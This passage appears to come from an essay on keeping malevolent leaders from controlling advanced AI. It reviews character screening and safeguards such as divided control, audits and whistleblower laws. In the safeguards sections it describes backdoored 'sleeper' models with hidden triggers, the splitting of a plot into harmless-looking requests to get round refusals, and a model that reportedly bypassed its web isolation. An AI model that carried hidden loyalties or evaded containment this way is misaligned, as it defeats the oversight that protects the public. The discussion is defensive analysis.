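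*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three language models on transcripts of real interviews. The models estimated the five main dimensions of personality, which don't include dark traits as such, and the highest correlation between their estimates and people's own questionnaire scores was only .27. Models have improved a lot since then, so this figure is probably out of date. Some researchers have begun to study dark traits, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on identifying narcissism from texts. There seems to be no published test of whether a model can recognise a psychopath who is trying to avoid detection.

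Even with better models, researchers will still need a reliable measure of malevolence to check the models' answers against. A model trained to predict questionnaire scores will also learn to reproduce the lies people tell on questionnaires. Candidates can also hire speechwriters or use another model to make their messages sound warmer.

A more promising use would be a faster background check, in which a model searches decades of emails, contracts and court records for broken promises and contradictory stories. This would rely on what people did, which is harder to fake than how they sound, but it would require access to a frightening amount of private material.

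### What a fairly good test would get wrong

Suppose a test catches 80% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 candidates, of whom 40 are malevolent, it flags 32 of the 40 and 96 of the other 960. A quarter of the 128 people flagged are therefore malevolent. If only 1.2% of the candidates are malevolent, that share falls to about one in eleven.

Existing tests are probably worse than this. The next table shows how well tests would perform at different correlations with the true trait. It assumes that the trait and the test scores follow bell curves, that the top 4% of people on the trait are malevolent, and that each test's cut-off wrongly flags 10% of the others.

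| Correlation with the true trait | Malevolent people caught, out of 40 | Others flagged, out of 960 | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .3 | 11 | 96 | 10% |
| .5 | 18 | 96 | 16% |
| .7 | 27 | 96 | 22% |
| .8 | 32 | 96 | 25% |

The example test therefore needs a correlation of about .8. Honest ratings by close acquaintances might come near .7 on optimistic assumptions. A questionnaire that candidates have a reason to fake could easily fall below .3.

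Whether a test is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. It would be outrageous to imprison 128 people when 96 of them aren't malevolent. Declining to promote them is much less serious, particularly if there are plenty of other candidates. Among the 872 people the example test doesn't flag, only 8 are malevolent, so picking from them reduces the chance of choosing a malevolent person from 4% to 0.9%.

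If one in four people flagged by a test is malevolent, rejecting everyone flagged makes sense when appointing a malevolent person is more than three times as bad as turning down a decent candidate. If only one in eleven is malevolent, the appointment has to be about ten times as bad. That might not be true for a middle manager, but appointing a malevolent person to control very powerful AI would be far more than ten times as bad, so even an inaccurate test could justify choosing someone else.

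A gentler use of the test is to investigate the people it flags. If the investigation had the same error rates as the test and its mistakes were unrelated to the test's, it would confirm about 26 of the 32 malevolent people and only about 10 of the 96 others. Nearly three-quarters of those who failed both stages would then be malevolent. But 14 of the original 40 malevolent people would have passed one of the stages, and the true number would probably be higher, because someone who can charm a tester can often charm an investigator too.

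A test can also give false reassurance. Suppose that 10 of the 40 malevolent people are patient and strategic, and that the test catches only 20% of them but 80% of the other 30. It misses 8 strategic people and 6 others, so the strategic share of the malevolent candidates rises from a quarter to more than half. The test has still done some good, because slightly fewer strategic people remain. But it does harm if employers treat a pass as proof of good character and stop watching the people who passed.

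A test's flags would be most reliable where malevolent people are most common. If 21% of candidates were malevolent, as they might be in a system that strongly rewarded ruthlessness, the example test would be right about roughly two-thirds of the people it flagged. But the people running such a system would be the least likely to use the test.

### Is it fair to test for character?

One objection is that screening punishes people for traits they didn't choose instead of for what they have done. Many people with dark traits never seriously harm anyone, and some work hard to behave well. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for traits people didn't choose, such as intelligence. Nobody has a right to run a country or an AI company, and losing a promotion is less serious than going to prison. This reply is convincing for a few very powerful posts but much weaker for ordinary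 jobs, where a wrong result could follow someone from one employer to the next. Althaus and Baumann accept that testing leaders might encourage personality testing in general.

Screening also intrudes on privacy. Investigators have to ask about marriages, friendships and psychiatric treatment, and a leaked file could ruin an innocent person. People who seek top-secret clearances accept this because the stakes are high and they can withdraw. But if candidates know that treatment will count against them, some will avoid therapy, including those who most want to change.

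The most serious danger is that rulers would use a test of malevolence against their opponents. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a desire to reform society, and locked them in hospitals. A government could similarly use an official test to disqualify its rivals on supposedly scientific grounds.

Independent testers, published methods and a right to appeal would help prevent the misuse of screening, but only in countries where courts and professional bodies can resist the government. Screening is therefore safer inside an organisation that already decides whom to promote, such as a civil service or an AI company, than in elections. Misuse by a company can unfairly deprive someone of a job, which is less harmful than a government using an election test to disqualify its opponents.

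The American Psychiatric Association also has a rule, adopted in 1973, that psychiatrists may not give a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. It is called the Goldwater rule, after Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. That year the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether he was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said that he wasn't, and many offered diagnoses without having met him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won.

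The Goldwater Rule allows screening that a candidate agrees to, but it prevents psychiatrists from warning the public about someone who refuses. Some psychiatrists think their duty to protect people should come first. Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued in 2018 that the rule also puts too much weight on interviews, since a person's public record and reports from people who know them can be at least as informative.

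They are probably right about interviews, especially with people who lie well. But the *Fact* survey shows what can happen when professionals judge a politician they dislike. A journalist can report that a candidate has cheated business partners or threatened staff without making a diagnosis, and voters can check the report. *What is malevolence?* makes a related point about private judgements. If calling someone malevolent means condemning him for life, people will hesitate even to consider it. They could instead think there is a 30% chance that a colleague has strong dark traits, treat him kindly, and still not put him in charge.

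## What could limit the power of malevolent people over advanced AI?

Several safeguards would make advanced AI harder for anyone to misuse, so they could stop a malevolent leader even if nobody had recognised the leader as malevolent. By late 2026 AI companies had partly adopted some of these safeguards, mostly voluntarily, but a person with enough authority can remove any of them. Political reforms can change who leads, but the evidence concerns leaders' competence more than their kindness. Genetic selection against dark traits would come too late for the first very powerful AI systems, and it would be the most dangerous proposal to get wrong.

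### Dividing control

An organisation can divide control of an AI so that nobody can train, alter or deploy it alone. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began requiring a second person to approve access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most capable model. If a rule like this also covered retraining, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal AI would have to recruit accomplices, any of whom could expose him.

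Rules that require more than one person to act together often don't apply to the person at the top. At least two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer. But the president alone can order them to launch, so the rule doesn't protect against a malevolent president.

Boards of directors are supposed to check chief executives, but they can't always do so in practice. Two cases show this, though neither is evidence about the executive's character. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Whether or not they were right, the directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out. At Meta, special shares give the founder most of the votes,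 so he can replace the directors who oversee him.

Governments could divide control of military AI by buying it from several suppliers, as Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends. A hidden loyalty built into one supplier's systems would then not affect the others. But the suppliers might all build on the same model, which could carry the loyalty into all their systems. A head of government can probably also choose the suppliers if he or she already has the power to choose the generals.

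Formal votes may also matter less than who provides the information. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which a nine-member council of officials and executives oversees all American AI. One company holds only three seats but gets its way because it also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

### AI that refuses to help

If machines replace the soldiers and clerks who could once refuse a tyrant's orders, developers could train the machines to refuse them. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one even if Anthropic asks. It tells Claude to judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, whether others can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. In its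 Model Spec, the published rules for its models, OpenAI makes a related commitment not to allow them to be used for purposes such as persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

AI models that refuse to help with a power grab are a promising safeguard because they can constrain even the people in charge. But an owner can retrain a model to comply, and Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. A plotter could also divide the work into requests that look harmless on their own, asking one copy of a model to plan bus routes for 3,000 people and another to find out who controls the power supply to a television station.

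Sometimes it is unclear which side is seizing power. In 1993 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, dissolved parliament without the constitutional authority to do so, and parliament responded by declaring his vice-president the acting president. Each side called the other's actions a coup. An AI that refused to help either side would have favoured whichever already had more military force.

Governments can also pressure a company that sets limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The agencies could buy from a competitor instead.

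### Audits for hidden loyalties

An AI that is secretly loyal to one person behaves normally until that person needs it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed how this could work by training a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Auditors can sometimes find such secrets. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

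Auditors cannot rule out a secret loyalty in a model just by talking to it. Suppose the loyalty activates only when someone types six particular words, chosen at random from a list of 7,776. There are about 2 × 10²³ possible phrases, so an auditor who tried a billion every second would need about seven million years to try them all. Auditors therefore have to look inside the model or at how the company trained it, which they can do only if the company allows it. They may also need an AI of their own to help them, and the people under suspicion could own the best one.

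In a voluntary White House accord on AI, six companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which later reports list as SpaceX) signed the accord on 29 September 2026.

The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

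The bigger problem is that auditors could find all the controls they look for working in a model that would help its owner overthrow the government. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first layer, which covers models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Auditors might read "alignment" as covering hidden loyalties, but if it means doing what the company's leaders want, a model secretly loyal to those leaders would pass.

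Some of the promised controls already existed and have failed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that an OpenAI model involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. A company that can't contain a model it is trying to contain is unlikely to have better safeguards against its own leaders.

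The companies will also choose their own auditors, as they do in financial auditing, where this has sometimes gone badly. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from it for other services than for the audits. Publication is another weak point, because companies may redact evidence and outsiders can't tell whether they have good reasons. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

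The accord leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. It also provides no auditor for the government's own use of AI, although a head of government seems better placed than a company to use AI to seize power.

### Security or wide access?

Good information security stops thieves from copying a model and employees from secretly altering it. 80,000 Hours counts internal security and audits among the more tractable ways to stop people from training AI to serve themselves. Security standards were still modest in 2025. When Anthropic tightened its security that May, it said the new measures were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and a malevolent executive would be among the most sophisticated.

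Security staff also answer to the people they might need to stop. One remedy would be to keep a tamper-proof record of every training run, with a copy held outside the company. A chief executive could still order a secret run, but would have to explain the computing time missing from the record.

Tight security can help a plotter, because fewer people can examine a model and might notice something wrong with it. If access is wide, so that courts, journalists, opposition parties and other countries all have AI about as good as the ruler's, they can use it to check his claims and defend their computers against his AI. Companies sell most of their models to the public, and some developers, such as DeepSeek, let anyone download the weights. But the most capable systems often stay inside the company for a while, and exclusive access would matter most during that period.

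If everyone can use a model, malevolent people can too, and anyone who can download it can train away its refusals. That risk is minor for a model that writes essays but very serious for one that can design a virus. It would make more sense to share access to dangerous abilities among a few institutions that distrust one another, such as a parliament, a supreme court and the security agencies of several allies. Nobody seems to have set up such an arrangement for the strongest models.

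### Whistleblowers

Audits and divided control both depend on someone being willing to speak up. A potential accomplice who can safely report a plot is a threat to the plotter, even if he never reports it.

Companies have sometimes made it harder for former employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

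Legal protection has improved since then. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects employees who assess safety risks at large AI developers and report a catastrophic risk. It also requires those developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

California's definition of a catastrophic risk doesn't fit a power grab well. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. A model that quietly served the developer's chief executive would not have escaped the developer's control. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer who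 discovered that a military AI would obey the president and ignore the courts might have to rely on other laws.

Automation may weaken this safeguard further. 80,000 Hours expects that AI could replace so many employees that very few people run a leading company, leaving few potential whistleblowers. Under its current constitution, Claude should basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. That caution is reasonable, since a mistaken AI could accuse thousands of innocent people, but it means that for now Claude wouldn't replace the whistleblowers lost to automation.

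### Which humans should be in control?

In November 2026 several leaders said that humans must always control AI. None of them said how anyone would check the humans.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to saying which humans should control AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes him as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". It also reports his call for an international agreement on four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good.

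That aspiration would exclude company bosses and unelected dictators. But all the checks he listed apply to developers, not governments. An elected leader can still be malevolent, and can stop serving the public once they no longer need its votes.

Burnham also told MPs that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". This is sensible if it means keeping terrorists away from dangerous models. But it also depends on someone being able to tell who the good actors are, and a mistake about that does more harm when fewer people control the models.

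The American and Chinese position is vaguer. President Xi urged AI safeguards at a White House summit in September, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

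The agreement could still prevent a faulty machine from starting a war. But it would not restrain a malevolent ruler, because a ruler who personally orders an army of robots to fire on a crowd meets the requirement that a human be involved. A rule against tyranny would have to specify how many people must agree, who appoints them, and whether they can refuse without losing their jobs or their lives.

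Human control could even conflict with other safeguards. If it means AI must obey whoever is in charge, an AI that refuses to help with a coup breaks the rule. Anthropic tries to avoid this conflict in its constitution by allowing Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being switched off. An international agreement could also distinguish refusing to help from undermining oversight, and it would be worth settling this before governments write "human control" into treaties.

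### Changing who leads

Althaus and Baumann suggest promoting democracy and reducing political instability, since revolutions favour people who are willing to murder and betray. They admit that many people already work on this and that people discovered many of the best measures, such as the separation of powers, long ago.

Democracy affects who leads. Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol (2011) compared more than 1,400 national leaders between 1848 and 2004, and found that democracies were about 20 percentage points more likely than autocracies to have highly educated leaders. In Sweden, where nearly all young men once took tests for military service, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found that men who later won elections had scored above average for both intelligence and leadership.

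But a clever person with a doctorate can be cruel, and a callous 18-year-old might impress a military psychologist. Experts rate autocrats as having darker personalities than other leaders, but hindsight biases these ratings. Democracy may protect people mainly by limiting what a bad leader can do and eventually removing him. In Jones and Olken's study, the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on economic growth, which fits this view. The protection would disappear if AI let the leader ignore parliament and cancel elections.

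Less combative politics might also help. Althaus and Baumann cite a finding that candidates with darker personalities run more negative campaigns. Such campaigns should work less well under ranked voting, where a candidate also needs second choices from a rival's supporters. No study seems to have tested whether ranked voting leads to kinder winners. Coalition government doesn't guarantee that a malevolent leader will be restrained, either. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 at the head of a coalition in which only three cabinet members were Nazis, and his partners thought they could control him.

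They also suggest having more women in power. The rough pooled rates of psychopathy are 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. At those rates, 7.4% of leaders would have psychopathy if 10% of leaders were women, and 5.4% would if half were women, a reduction of about a quarter. This assumes that selection works the same way for both sexes, and the original rates are very uncertain.

Choosing leaders by lot removes any advantage that ruthless people have in competing for power. If psychopathy has a correlation of .1 with gaining power, 3.8% of one-in-a-million leaders are psychopaths, and a lottery would lower the rate to the population's 1.2%. But if the correlation is −.1, a lottery would raise the rate from 0.3% to 1.2%. A lottery is therefore most useful where competition most favors ruthless people, but the winners there are also the least likely to allow it.

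Choosing officials by lot has a long history. Athens filled most of its offices this way but elected its generals, because they needed skill. From 1268 Venice chose its doge through ten rounds that alternated lotteries with votes, which made it very hard to know whom to bribe. In a laboratory experiment by Joël Berger and colleagues (2020), highly confident leaders abused their position more if they had won it in a competition than if they had been chosen partly at random.

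A single ruler chosen by lot could still be malevolent, and would probably be inexperienced and depend on advisers. If the adviser were an AI, whoever trained it might hold the real power. A large panel is safer, because a majority of 100 randomly chosen people will almost never be malevolent. Ireland used such a panel of 99 citizens and a chair to debate abortion in 2016 and 2017, though it could only make recommendations. Similar panels could decide what rules an AI should follow. But most people decline invitations to join, so the members are partly self-selected, and someone eager for power is unlikely to decline.

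### Screening the people AI learns from

Althaus and Baumann also propose screening anyone whose judgement shapes a very powerful AI. Under some alignment plans, a person or small group gives feedback that guides increasingly capable systems. If one person's feedback determined the AI's values, those values might reflect that person's cruelty.

Current practice spreads this influence among more people. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers. If each did the same amount of work, one malevolent contractor would have supplied 2.5% of the data, and the data from the other 39 would mostly have outweighed it. Developers now also use AI systems to grade answers against written rules. Screening therefore matters less for the raters than for the few people who write the rules, choose the training data and approve the final version.

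Whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer, would make the choice of person far more important. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy in which copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people do most of the work. A company could copy one psychopath a million times, so Althaus and Baumann think it crucial to screen the first people to be copied. Copying many different people would limit the damage from a mistake in screening. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that competition might still favour the more ruthless copies later.

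The technology is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and researchers would still have to turn a wiring diagram of it into a working copy.

Screening the people who would train AI or be copied requires tests that malevolent people can't pass by lying, and no such tests exist yet. A government could also misuse the screening by declaring that only people loyal to the ruling party are kind enough to pass.

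### Selecting against dark traits

The most controversial proposal concerns genetic enhancement. Althaus and Baumann argue that if people start using it, particularly to create extraordinarily intelligent children, it would be important to select against dark traits as well, because a brilliant sadist might do more harm than many brilliant and kind people could undo. They do not advocate enhancement itself.

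Selection can only work if genes influence the traits. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for, not the share of one person's trait that comes from genes. Althaus and Baumann put the heritability of personality in general at 30 to 50%. A small twin study by Philip Vernon and colleagues (2008) estimated 64% for psychopathy, 59% for narcissism and 31% for Machiavellianism.

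Predicting a trait from DNA is much harder than showing that it is heritable. Polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants, explain at most a few per cent of the differences between people in ordinary personality traits. The closest study for dark traits is by Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues (2022), who searched the DNA of 85,359 people for links to antisocial behaviour and found clear ones in only one gene. The genetic influences on antisocial behaviour also overlapped heavily with those on depression. Parents who used a score based on these results might mostly select against unhappiness, and a patient, law-abiding psychopath might have a low score.

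Althaus and Baumann would prefer to reject only embryos with extreme scores, say the top 1%, and leave the average almost unchanged. This does very little with a weak score. If 4% of people are malevolent and a score explains 4% of the differences in malevolence (probably better than anything available now), rejecting the top 1% of embryos would lower the rate of malevolence to about 3.9%. Even a score that explained half of the differences would lower it only to about 3.5%.

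Choosing the lowest-scoring of ten embryos would work better, because it shifts the whole distribution. With the same weak score, the rate among children chosen this way would be about 2.4%. But few couples produce ten healthy embryos, and even if these children made up 5% of births, the national rate would still be about 3.9%.

Embryo selection would also take decades to affect who holds power. A child whose parents chose her embryo in 2027 would turn 35 in 2062, so selection could not affect who controls the first very powerful AI systems. It matters mainly if technological progress is slow, or if enhanced people become powerful much later.

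### Warnings from eugenics

Althaus and Baumann consider public advocacy of selection for personality premature, and warn that even mentioning it could inspire misuse. They think shifting any trait by more than one or two standard deviations might do more harm than good, since too much trust makes people easy to exploit and a little narcissism may help an entrepreneur.

The history of forced sterilisation gives reasons for more than caution. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised over 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. A 1935 Oklahoma law looks uncomfortably like a plan to reduce malevolence. It ordered the sterilisation of people with three convictions for serious crimes, but exempted embezzlers. Jack Skinner, whose first offence was stealing chickens, would have been sterilised, but a banker who had embezzled a fortune would not. The law targeted crude,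 poor criminals and spared careful ones in good jobs, whom Althaus and Baumann fear most. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1942.

Letting parents choose freely among embryos would differ in an important way from forced sterilisation, but the choice could stop being free even without a law. If insurers or schools asked for a child's score, parents who had refused the test would be at a disadvantage, and children with bad scores might grow up under suspicion for things they had never done. Rich parents would also have the most access to the technology.

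Collecting the data is risky too. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann suggested that a company such as 23andMe, which had over 10 million customers, could offer personality tests alongside its DNA tests. In 2023, hackers obtained information on 6.9 million 23andMe customers and advertised lists of people with Jewish or Chinese ancestry. The leak would have been far worse if it had included psychopathy scores. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

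The most serious danger is that a regime could breed people to be obedient. Althaus and Baumann worry that a government could label rebellion and independence "antisocial tendencies" and select against them. After a few generations, there might be few people left who would resist, and this change would be much harder to reverse than the effects of propaganda. A regime could also use an accurate score to select callous children to be its soldiers and police. The proposal could then create the kind of permanent tyranny it was meant to prevent. Since its benefits are small, distant and uncertain, researchers should study these dangers well before anyone attempts selection.

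### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What it requires | How it could fail | How someone could abuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing control | Several people who can really say no | The leader appoints or intimidates them all | A faction blocks decisions it dislikes |
| AI that refuses to help | Training that survives pressure and trickery | The owner retrains it or splits up the task | The developer decides which governments are legitimate |
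| Audits for hidden loyalties | Access to weights and training data | Auditors depend on the company or don't look | A government plants its own loyalty during an inspection |
| Information security | Protection against senior insiders | The leader controls the security staff | Secrecy hides a plot |
| Wide access | Rivals with comparable AI | The best systems stay private | Criminals and terrorists use the same models |
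| Whistleblower protection | Human witnesses and safe channels | Automation leaves few witnesses | Rivals make false accusations |
| Pledges of human control | Agreement on who decides and who checks them | One dictator counts as human control | A ruler bans AI from refusing his orders |
| Democracy and fairer competition | Elections and courts that leaders obey | Voters choose a malevolent leader | A ruler rewrites election rules as "reform" |
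| Selection by lot | A fair lottery and real authority | Advisers or their AI take over | Organisers rig the draw or the briefings |
| Screening trainers and people to be copied | Tests that liars can't pass | Patient psychopaths pass | A regime selects for loyalty |
| Genetic selection | Accurate scores and decades of time | Effects are too weak or too late | A regime breeds obedience or callousness |

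Most of the safeguards in the upper half of the table don't require testing anyone's character, and engineers and lawmakers could start on them now. They have to be in place early because, as 80,000 Hours warns, people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. One reason to hope for agreement is that most powerful people would lose badly if a rival seized total power. As long as none of them can be sure of winning, each has a selfish reason to accept limits that also bind the others, but that reason weakens once one of them pulls ahead.
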